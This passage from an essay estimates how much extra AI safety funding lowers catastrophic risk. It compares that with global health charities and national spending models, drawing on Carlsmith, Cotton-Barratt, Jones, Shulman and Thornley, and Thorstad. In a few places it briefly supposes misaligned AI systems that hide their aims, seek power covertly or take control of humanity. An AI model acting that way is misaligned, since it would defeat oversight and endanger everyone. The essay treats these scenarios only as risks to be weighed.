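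By Ana's estimates, alignment work reduces the risk by 7 percentage points on average, and more than nine-tenths of that reduction comes from the case where alignment is hard. She should therefore want methods that would still work on very capable models that hide their aims. By Ben's estimates, alignment work helps only if alignment is fairly easy, and even then it reduces the risk by at most 7.2 points. He should care more about making sure that every company uses methods that already work. The 17% figure alone would not have shown either of them which kind of work to favor.

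### Averaging several people's estimates

An estimator who doesn't know whom to trust might combine several people's figures by taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. For the geometric mean of odds, the estimator converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back to a probability.

These methods can give very different answers. Applied to the three expected risks in the table above (0.3%, 9.9% and 90%), they give:

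| Method | Result | Result if the lowest figure were one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary mean | 33.5% | 33.4% |

One very confident sceptic can therefore pull the geometric mean down sharply, while the ordinary mean barely changes whether a sceptic says 0.3% or one in a million. A very confident pessimist can similarly pull the geometric mean up.

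The best way to average people's estimates depends on why they disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the ordinary mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%, makes more sense when each expert has different evidence, because strong evidence from one of them should then count for a lot.

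Soares and the superforecasters have incompatible pictures of what happens after a misaligned system is released, so the ordinary mean suits their estimates better. But it gives Soares's view a third of the weight, which few people would do on reflection. If Soares gets 10% of the weight and the others get 45% each, the mean falls from 33.5% to 13.6%. The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of method, so anyone making an estimate should state both.

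### Checks on a finished estimate

A common fault is to remove effort from one premise and leave it in another. The worked example has this fault. It raised the fourth and fifth premises but left the third at 40%, a figure that reflects Carlsmith's expectation of decades of research progress and of people watching for deception. Without deliberate alignment work, there would be less of both. If the third premise rose to 50%, the baseline would be

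0.50 × 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 20.9%,

and the work would be worth 11 points instead of 6.8.

Removing the effect of all alignment work also matters when comparing different people's estimates. Suppose someone uses the same premises but gets an expected risk of 5% instead of 9.9%, because she is more optimistic than Carlsmith about the remedies alignment researchers will find. If she thinks their work removes 75% of the risk, her baseline is 5% / 0.25, or 20%, almost the same as the 20.9% above.

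Estimators can also count companies' responses twice. The 16.7% estimate already accounts for companies fixing faults for commercial reasons, which is why the fourth premise has a probability of 80% and not higher. Someone who then halves the result because "companies would fix it anyway" gets 8.4%, which is lower than the expected risk with alignment work included. Double counting can also happen between premises. Fear of lawsuits makes risky systems less attractive to companies, which lowers the probability of the third premise. If the third premise is true, companies find such systems attractive despite that fear, so it should count for less in the fourth.

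Carlsmith's values also rest on old evidence. He chose them in 2021, when he thought researchers might have up to 50 years to make progress. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, researchers will have had much less time, so an estimator can't just set the first premise to 100% and keep the third at 40%. Soares said he would be far more hopeful if AGI came after 2070. Some newer evidence is a reason to lower the third premise, though, since language models learned more about human norms from text than many people expected.

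An estimator can also check the result by estimating the chance that things go well, without looking at the first answer. If the premises give a 17% risk but the estimator feels only 60% confident of avoiding catastrophe, which implies a 40% risk, the two answers are inconsistent by 23 points. The probability given to one of the premises may be too low, or the estimator may have in mind a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

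## From the baseline to the effect of one more unit of safety work

A high baseline does not by itself make additional safety work valuable. In the example built on Carlsmith's premises, all deliberate alignment work, including future work, lowers the risk from 16.7% to 9.9%. One more dollar can only reduce the 9.9% that would remain after everyone else's expected efforts.

Suppose new evidence raised the baseline to 30% but left the remaining risk at 9.9%, because the technology turned out to be more dangerous and alignment methods more effective than people had thought. Alignment work as a whole would lower the risk by about 20 percentage points instead of 7, but the next dollar spent on it would be worth no more than before. A higher baseline makes the next dollar more valuable only if the remaining risk is also higher and more work can still lower it.

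### Easy, intermediate and near-impossible alignment

The effect of extra work depends heavily on how hard alignment is. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Difficulty of alignment | Chance | Baseline risk | Risk with the work people expect | Risk if that work doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy once someone works on it | 50% | 40% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| Nearly impossible | 20% | 95% | 94% | 93.8% |
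| Average | | 51% | 25.3% | 23.2% |

If alignment is easy, existing researchers will probably find the necessary methods without help. A new team would mostly repeat their work, although it might persuade a slow company to adopt those methods.

At intermediate difficulty, the outcome is uncertain. Researchers might find a good method a few months after a company has released a dangerous system, or might test nine promising ideas but not the tenth, which would have worked. Extra work can decide the outcome here.

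If alignment is nearly impossible, even twice as much research changes little. Delay might help more, because it gives governments time to agree on limits and researchers time to look for a different kind of AI. MIRI recommends halting progress for reasons like these. But if companies eventually build the same systems by the same methods, a delay only postpones the catastrophe, though people would still gain the extra years.

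In this example, about three-quarters of the gap between the baseline and the expected risk comes from the easy case, but 86% of the benefit of doubling the work comes from the intermediate case. A field could therefore have prevented a great deal of risk even if more work would now prevent little.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows which row of that table describes the real world. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple way to estimate the value of work on a problem of unknown difficulty. He defines the difficulty, D, as the total resources needed to solve the problem. In his model, spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem. Since D is unknown, each extra dollar has a small chance of being the one that reaches it.

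The method is for problems whose difficulty, D, people can't guess to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D. The cost of giving every child a laptop fails this test, because someone could estimate it fairly well. The cost of developing an economical fusion reactor may pass.

For such a problem, a reasonable first approximation spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest one y. D is then as likely to lie between $10 billion and $100 billion as between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The chance that total spending of z is enough is

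P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling z adds ln 2 to the numerator, whatever z was before, so returns are logarithmic. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion helps as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion.

If people have already spent z without solving the problem, D must be greater than z, which becomes the new lower limit. The chance that an extra amount Δ solves it is then

ln(1 + Δ/z) / ln(y/z), or roughly Δ / (z × ln(y/z)) when Δ is small.

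Past spending by others affects the result of this formula far more than the upper limit, y. Ten times as much past spending makes the next dollar roughly a tenth as useful, whereas y appears only inside a logarithm. This is fortunate, because past spending can be counted more reliably than anyone can guess how hard alignment might be.

The approximation can fail when a solution also needs a large amount of predictable work, such as testing a method on every company's largest models, because doing less than that amount won't be enough. Failures can also be more informative than the formula allows. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who tries approaches of unknown quality, so a failure may mean either that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. Alignment researchers face the same ambiguity when a training method doesn't generalise.

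Alignment is also probably many problems rather than one. Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field should show roughly logarithmic returns too, provided that its problems vary widely in difficulty, the harder ones aren't generally more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. He modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them in parallel. When total resources rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of one more unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

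Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case where some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, so progress towards the best possible answer stays bounded however long people search. Logarithmic returns are a sensible starting assumption for alignment, but nobody has shown that the field follows them.

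### What an extra $100 million might do

As an illustration, take the remaining risk of 9.9% and assume that research could remove half of it, or 4.95 percentage points. Assume also that people have spent $2 billion on AI safety so far, and that the total they need to spend is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from there to $2 trillion. The chance that an extra $100 million is decisive is

ln(2.1/2) / ln(2,000/2) ≈ 0.7%.

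It therefore lowers the risk by 0.7% of 4.95 points, or about 0.035 percentage points.

The $2 billion figure is out of date. Trace, a database run by the funding platform Manifund, tracks about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. Using $2.8 billion instead, the extra $100 million has a 0.53% chance of being decisive and lowers the risk by about 0.026 percentage points.

Even $2.8 billion is probably too low for this purpose. Trace covers grants and donations, some of them estimated, and lists only one government body among its sources. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors put about $268 million into safety startups. Trace doesn't cover companies' spending on their own safety teams either. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people working on safety at four AI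 companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. If each costs $1 million a year including computing power, which is a guess, they add almost $0.4 billion a year.

A more serious problem is that past spending is the wrong quantity to use, because the 9.9% estimate already includes the work other people will do before advanced AI arrives. The extra $100 million adds to whatever they will have spent by then, and that total is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $0.57 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double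 counting.

If advanced AI is four years away and funders keep giving at the 2026 rate, total spending will reach roughly $10 billion before it arrives. The same $100 million then does much less:

| Total spending by others | Chance that an extra $100 million is decisive | Fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.71% | 0.035 |
| $2.8 billion | 0.53% | 0.026 |
| $5 billion | 0.33% | 0.016 |
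| $10 billion | 0.19% | 0.009 |

The last row is the most consistent with a remaining risk of 9.9%. Raising the upper limit on difficulty from $2 trillion to $20 trillion would lower its result only from 0.009 to 0.006.

Dividing the 6.8 points that all alignment work removes by $10 billion would instead give 0.068 points per $100 million, which is more than seven times too high. That figure is the average effect of the field's spending, and the next grant achieves less than the average one because the easiest gains come first.

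### Estimates per person and per programme

Some published estimates measure safety work by headcount instead of spending. As of 2025, the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, and 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. Neither figure includes everyone who contributes. Of 954 AI safety papers counted in 2026, only 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them.

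A calculation in "microdooms" gives the effect of one extra career. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or 0.0001 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the field had 350 workers, that an ideal field would have 100,000, that growing from one worker to the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 points, and that returns are logarithmic. One more worker then averts

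0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 49 microdooms.

With 1,100 workers, the same formula gives about 16. If we instead start from the 4.95 points of removable risk in the example above, spread between 1,100 and 100,000 workers, we get about 10.

The figure of 49 requires a baseline above 20%, since work can't remove more risk than exists. It also implies that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 percentage points, leaving only 10 for the next 99,650 people to remove.

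There are two simpler versions of the calculation. The first assumes that the existing 350 people lower the risk by 10 points in total, an average of 286 microdooms each. This is B − W divided by the number of workers, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of an additional worker. Individual contributions also differ widely from the average. If a tenth of the workers do nine-tenths of the good, the median worker averts only about 31 microdooms. The second version assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 workers would remove 10 points at a steady rate, or about 10 microdooms per worker. This requires a remaining risk of at least 10%, but no particular baseline.

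The Center for AI Safety, an American research and training organisation, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into the field. The models measure benefits without using the baseline, in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by a research scientist, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. Each estimate compares the research expected with and without the programme, so it already makes some allowance for work that would have happened anyway.

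The estimate for a $110,000 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, is 360 research years, or about 3,300 per million dollars. The estimate for the $9 million Atlas Fellowship is 43 research years, or fewer than five per million dollars. But *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of the inputs were second-hand guesses made after a short moment of thought, and that nobody had discussed the values for Atlas with its key organisers. The 700-fold difference is therefore weak evidence that the workshop was even ten times more cost-effective.

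Converting research years into risk gives another reason for doubt. If an extra career averts 10 microdooms and lasts ten years, each year averts one microdoom. The workshop would then lower the risk by 0.036 percentage points for $110,000, about as much as $100 million does in the most favourable row of the table. It is much more likely that the models greatly overestimate how much new research it caused than that the workshop was this cost-effective.

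In the models, research is also worth 20% less for each year it is delayed, so a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thought later research was more valuable, because it could use more advanced AI, would favour programmes for students much more. But if advanced AI arrives within eight years, research that starts after it arrives will be too late to affect how people build it.

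### Work that would have happened anyway

When an organisation hires someone, the benefit is the difference between what happens with that person and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a new researcher would produce 10 units of useful work a year and the runner-up would have produced 8 in the same job. If the runner-up leaves the field, hiring the stronger candidate adds 2 units a year. If the runner-up takes another safety job that would have stayed empty and produces 7 units there, the field gains 9.

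The correction is therefore large when jobs are scarce and small when people are scarce. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its growth, but it was also recruiting, which gave it a reason to stress the shortage. Some training fellowships receive thousands of applications for each round, yet many accept fewer people than they have room for. Even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so the strongest rejected applicants may be about as good as the weakest accepted ones. Experienced research leaders are probably much harder to replace than beginners.

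Companies would also have paid for some of the work. Customers want models that tell the truth and resist attempts to make them break their rules, so a donor who funds research on these traits may only save a company money. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* finds some improvement in OpenAI's output of safety research and argues that a rational company would do more as its models grow more powerful. Donors should discount the value of work that companies will soon have reason to do themselves. They should discount research on hidden power-seeking much less, because few customers would notice that behavior.

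Without a grant, safety work would often still be done, but later. If a company would have developed the same test 18 months later, the grant lets people use it 18 months earlier. That earlier use could be most of the test's value if advanced AI is two years away, but very little of it if advanced AI is twenty years away.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more useful and so brings dangerous systems closer. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Critics argue that by turning awkward text predictors into popular products, it attracted investment and intensified the race. Christiano has replied that companies would soon have found something similar without him, and that researchers needed a basic method that worked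 before they could study harder alignment problems.

If Christiano's first point is right and companies would soon have developed the method themselves, his group did little to speed up AI, but also little to make it safer. A defence of the research then has to rest mainly on what alignment researchers learned by having the method early.

Similar worries apply to warnings about AI. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who takes seriously the claim that talk of the danger helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up progress. It also quotes the future head of Conjecture, an AI safety company, who in 2020 advised strong engineers to consider working for OpenAI or DeepMind. It is very hard to measure how much the warnings or the advice affected the pace of AI.

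Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, points out that if others spend R dollars a year on a problem, one extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years. At $1.85 billion a year, an extra $100 million brings it forward by about 20 days. Solving fusion 20 days sooner would give society 20 more days of cheap power, but solving alignment 20 days sooner matters only if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in that gap. Accelerating dangerous AI by roughly the same 20 days could therefore cancel the benefit.

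A $100 million programme that also brought advanced AI forward by 20 days would therefore achieve nothing on balance, because losing those days would remove as much safety work by others as the programme added. This assumes that other funders spend at a steady rate and do about as much good per dollar. Research that only reveals dangerous behaviour probably speeds up AI much less than research that makes agents more reliable at long tasks.

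### Money that attracts or displaces other money

A donor's money also changes how much others give. Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funding stays the same, which he believes is approximately correct, but he notes that it could change in either direction. Successful early work may attract more money after a few years. In the long run, other funders may move away from a problem because someone else has taken the best opportunities.

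A donor who pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded can still do good, because Coefficient can then spend its money on something else. If the alternative is 80% as good, the donor loses only a fifth of the expected benefit. The loss is much greater if the other funder spends the money outside AI safety or can't find anyone to spend it on.

*Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a case where early funding may have attracted more funding. In August 2023 four people used a Manifund programme to give $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group. Timaeus grew, then merged with Resolution, an alignment organisation that received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The post values the original stake at $7.6 million, more than the programme had ever given away. But this is the best example the programme could choose, other donors might have funded Timaeus in 2023,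 and Resolution might have won the grant without it.

Available funding could soon grow much faster than the number of people able to use it. The OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic hold stakes worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Coefficient's chief executive estimates in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that new donors could give about $40 billion a year to all causes if they spent 10% of their assets annually. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models a scenario in which $6.84 billion a year becomes available for AI safety in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well and can't use the full amount until 2033.

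That limit may be too low, since Coefficient alone expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, although that figure covers a wider range of work. If the scenario is roughly right, most extra money for ordinary research in 2028 would go unused. Money spent earlier on training research leaders or starting organisations could do more good, because it would let the field use the later funding.

An estimator can include these corrections in the same formula by adjusting the amount of new work. In an invented example, a $100 million programme includes $25 million of work that companies would have paid for anyway. It also brings advanced AI forward by five days, which leaves others without time to do another $25 million of safety work. But it attracts $20 million that would not otherwise have gone to safety, so the net addition is $70 million. With $10 billion of other spending, this lowers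 the risk by about 0.0065 percentage points, or 65 microdooms.

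## Comparing AI safety with other uses of money

A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs a common unit, and the simplest is the expected number of living people that a donation saves. In the most favourable calculation above, an extra $100 million lowers the risk by 0.035 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today, the money saves

0.00035 × 8.2 billion ≈ 2.9 million expected lives,

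or one for every $35. With a remaining risk one hundred times smaller, and everything else the same, the cost would be $3,500.

That is close to what the best global health charities achieve. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with programmes that pay families to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 with malaria nets.

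The $35 figure is too low because it leaves out most of other funders' future spending. Including $10 billion of that spending raises the cost to about $135 a life. The other corrections above, which bring the fall in risk to 0.0065 points, raise it to about $190. At that cost, AI safety saves 19 to 29 times as many lives per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. It would lose that lead if the remaining risk were only about 0.3% to 0.5% instead of 9.9%.

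The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, falls inside that range. It implies a cost of about $4,900 per life saved, so a donor who shares their view has little reason to prefer either cause on these grounds. A donor who agrees with the worried experts should strongly prefer AI safety.

GiveWell's figures are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, and the next grant will probably achieve less. Its malaria medicine grants in March 2024 ranged from about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, to $6,500 in Togo. Large donors are now paying for many of the cheapest opportunities. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) notes that GiveWell has lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations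 for 2027–2028*, expects the new money to lower the return on further grants again. If the cost of saving a life rises in proportion, by a third, the range of GiveWell's averages becomes roughly $4,700 to $7,300, and the remaining risk at which the two causes tie falls to between 0.25% and 0.4%.

Counting years of life instead of lives cuts AI safety's lead over the health charities by about a third. Many of the people those charities save are small children, who might have 60 years ahead of them, whereas the average person alive today has perhaps 40.

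The two sets of figures also rest on very different evidence. Researchers have tested nets and vitamin supplements in trials, and charities can count the children they reach. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* gives a rough cross-check. The organisation directed $427 million in a year and expects to save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000, even though some of the grants had other aims. Nobody can check the $190 figure for AI in this way. A donor who has seen many speculative estimates turn out too high should therefore discount it more heavily, and a discount of about 95% would remove its lead.

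### If a takeover leaves survivors

All these AI figures assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, but Ord and Greaves point out that it might not. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, the cost of saving a life through AI safety doubles to about $375. If it would kill a tenth, the cost is about $1,900. AI safety and the health charities cost the same per life saved when the expected share of people killed falls to between 3% and 5%.

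There is little evidence about this share, so a donor has to choose it by judgment. The adjustment applies to estimates of takeover or existential catastrophe, but not to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which covers only extinction. A count of deaths also leaves out what survivors would lose by living permanently under the control of AI systems, which some people would consider nearly as bad as dying.

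### How much a country should spend

A government that spends on AI safety gives up some of its citizens' consumption to protect their lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, analyses this choice using the methods economists apply to road safety and pollution. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of the country's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person ($85,000).

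Safety spending may remove only some of the risk, so Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. A single extinction risk arrives at the end of a fixed period, ten years in the central case. If safety spending over the period adds up to z years of national output, the risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^z].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending at all, which makes it a baseline. The share of the risk that spending could ever remove is φ, and ξ is the share of that removable part which one full year's output would eliminate. Jones's central values are a 1% risk, with φ and ξ both at 50%. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

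| Assumption changed | Best annual spending (share of output) | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
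| A year's output eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

A higher risk always justifies a bigger budget. More effective spending raises the best budget at first, because each dollar achieves more, and then lowers it, because the country can do most of the work for less money. Even with a 1% chance of extinction, the best budget is zero if either effectiveness figure is a fifth of its central-case value. It is also zero if the risk is only 0.1%.

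Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the best budget was at least 1% in 87% of simulations. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these results. The budgets are high because a life is valued at $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. One percent of American output is about $290 billion, more than 150 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

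A simple check suggests that these budgets are too large for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the formulas in the March 2025 version include all ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

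In the ten-year case, counting the full cost means the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same budget. The model then supports spending 8.3% of output when the risk without spending is 5%, and 15.8% when it is 10%. If that risk is below about 2.4%, the model supports no spending, given Jones's central values for effectiveness. The share of simulations favouring a budget of at least 1% would also fall, especially where the risk cannot exceed 2%. Jones's conclusion still holds for someone who accepts the 5% or 10% medians from the survey of AI researchers, but not for someone who puts the baseline at 1%. Those medians are expected risks, so the matching figures for δ₀ would be somewhat higher.

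The model also favors the case for safety spending by assuming that misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that work of this kind takes this for granted.

Jones's assumptions about effectiveness would also change the donor's comparison. If a full year of American output removed half of the removable risk, an extra $100 million would save about 970 expected lives worldwide, at roughly $100,000 each, even with a remaining risk of 9.9%. Malaria nets would then be far better value. This cost per life is more than 500 times the $190 figure, entirely because of different beliefs about what money can achieve. People who agree on the risk can therefore still disagree on the comparison. Jones chose values to suit spending on the scale of a national economy, so they probably understate what the first few hundred million dollars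 can do.

### The case for government action

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Taking Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of

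1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%.

If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people in the next decade would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. Allowing for Americans who will die of other causes first, the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

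Cutting existential risk from AI from 1% to 0.9% would save 340,000 expected American lives, worth $3.4 trillion if the government values each life at $10 million. Any programme that achieved this for a few hundred billion dollars would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in these figures. If the risk per year stayed constant over the century, Ord's 10% estimate would imply a 1.05% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade, but the chance could be several times higher if advanced AI arrives in that decade. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period might be more than ten years away, but note that people may be better prepared by then.

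Their argument is partly a response to longtermists, who often base the case for prevention on the huge number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that, by this reasoning, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it weighs the interests of people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think that following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

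A government and a charitable donor can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate. In the corrected example, $100 million of AI safety work saves about 22,000 expected American lives, at roughly $4,500 each. That is excellent value for a government willing to spend up to $10 million per life, but only about average for a donor who could save a child's life in Nigeria for the same price. If the remaining risk were a thousand times smaller, the work would still pass the government's test but would be a poor use of the donor's money.

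### Risk and growth

Delaying advanced AI, or not building it, is also an alternative to safety research. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask how large a risk of immediate extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI and by 5–40% a year with well-aligned AI.

The tolerable risk depends almost entirely on how much people value becoming very rich. If wellbeing rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, with no limit, the tolerable risk ranges from 5.5% to 91%, depending on the growth rate and on how much people discount the future. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, as it does under the stronger risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the tolerable risk is at most 0.0013%, or about one in 75,000. For growth of 30% a year and a discount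 rate of 1%, the tolerable risk is 69% under the first assumption and 0.0007% under the second.

Growiec and Prettner tested 20 combinations of growth and discounting. A remaining risk of 9.9% is acceptable in 18 of them under the first assumption and in none under the second. Someone who accepts the second assumption should compare safety research with delaying AI as well as with malaria nets, since any research programme that leaves the risk above one in 75,000 has not reduced it enough. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety under either assumption.

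By contrast, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner's other 2025 paper, shows that people who face a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in avoiding it. An investment that pays off in fifty years is worth making only if someone will be there to benefit. At an extinction risk of 0.2% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving that long, but at 2% a year the chance is 36%.

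### Future generations and Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad uses similar reasoning to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Many longtermists believe both that the risk this century is high and that preventing extinction would secure an enormously long future. Thorstad points out that these beliefs conflict if later centuries are just as dangerous.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every later century carries a risk r. Someone who survives this century's danger can then expect a future worth

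v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

A cut of one percentage point in this century's risk is worth 0.01 × v/r. The table gives that value in centuries, so that 1 means the whole value of one century:

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Value of a one-point cut now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 10 |

With a constant 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a given number of percentage points is worth a twentieth of what it is worth with a constant 1% risk, because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, whether the constant risk is 1% or 20%. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one century, and a higher baseline doesn't strengthen the case for AI safety.

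The last row describes a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Under this assumption, a high risk now makes the case for action much stronger. But the later risk has to be very low. For humanity to have even a one in a million chance of surviving a million centuries, the average risk must be below about 0.0014% a century. Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting such a fall, including economic growth and settlement of other planets, and finds none strong enough.

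One reply from economics is a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, in which growth first raises existential risk and then lowers it as richer people spend more of their income on safety. Growiec and Prettner note that the decline in risk depends on people noticing the danger and coordinating. It would not happen if AI took control with fixed values that ignored the risk. The model also fits dangers that grow with consumption, such as pollution, better than a single decision to build a dangerous machine.

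A better reply for AI safety is that misaligned AI may be a one-off danger, because the first systems able to take over will arrive only once. If people keep control through that period, they will know how to build AI that obeys them, and they can use it to protect themselves from engineered pandemics and other threats. But each new generation of AI might need new alignment methods, and then the danger would return. Evidence for a high baseline is consistent with both possibilities. The danger is probably temporary if the baseline is high because the first transition will be rushed, but if the reason is that nobody can control systems smarter than people, surviving the first ones may only postpone the problem.

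Defenders can also appeal to uncertainty. Someone with only 10% confidence in the time of perils, who otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should value a one-point cut at

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 1.05 centuries,

about 20 times its value if the danger is certain to persist. Nearly all of this comes from the less likely case. Thorstad's objection therefore lowers the long-term value of safety work considerably without making it small, unless a person is almost certain that the danger will last or distrusts decisions that rest on unlikely but enormous benefits.

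The objection hardly affects the case based on people alive today. They gain from surviving the next few decades whether or not humanity lasts for a million years.

### Comparing causes when outcomes are uncertain

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users choose ranges for the inputs, and the model simulates many possible outcomes instead of multiplying single best guesses. For an existential risk project, the inputs include the chance that it has any effect and the chance that the effect is harmful.

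The chance of harm cancels some of the expected benefit. In the example of $190 a life, suppose that the work has an 80% chance of lowering the risk and a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount. The net benefit is then 60% of the original, and the cost rises to about $310 a life. The work becomes as expensive per life as the health charities only if the chance of helping falls to about 52%. Someone who thinks that alignment research started the race between AI companies might put that chance below 50%.

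Simulation also shows how rarely an AI safety grant would matter. In the corrected example, $100 million has about a one in 15,000 chance of preventing the deaths of 8.2 billion people, and otherwise saves nobody. The same money spent on health would almost certainly save around 20,000 people. The AI safety grant has more than 25 times the expected value, but many donors would still choose to fund health.

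Rethink Priorities distinguishes several attitudes that might explain such a preference. One is a wish to avoid making no difference. A simple way to represent it is to raise the probability of success to a power greater than 1, which shrinks small probabilities far more than large ones:

| Power applied to the probability | AI safety, in equivalent lives | Health charities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no aversion to risk) | 533,000 | 20,000 |
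| 1.2 | 77,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.4 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
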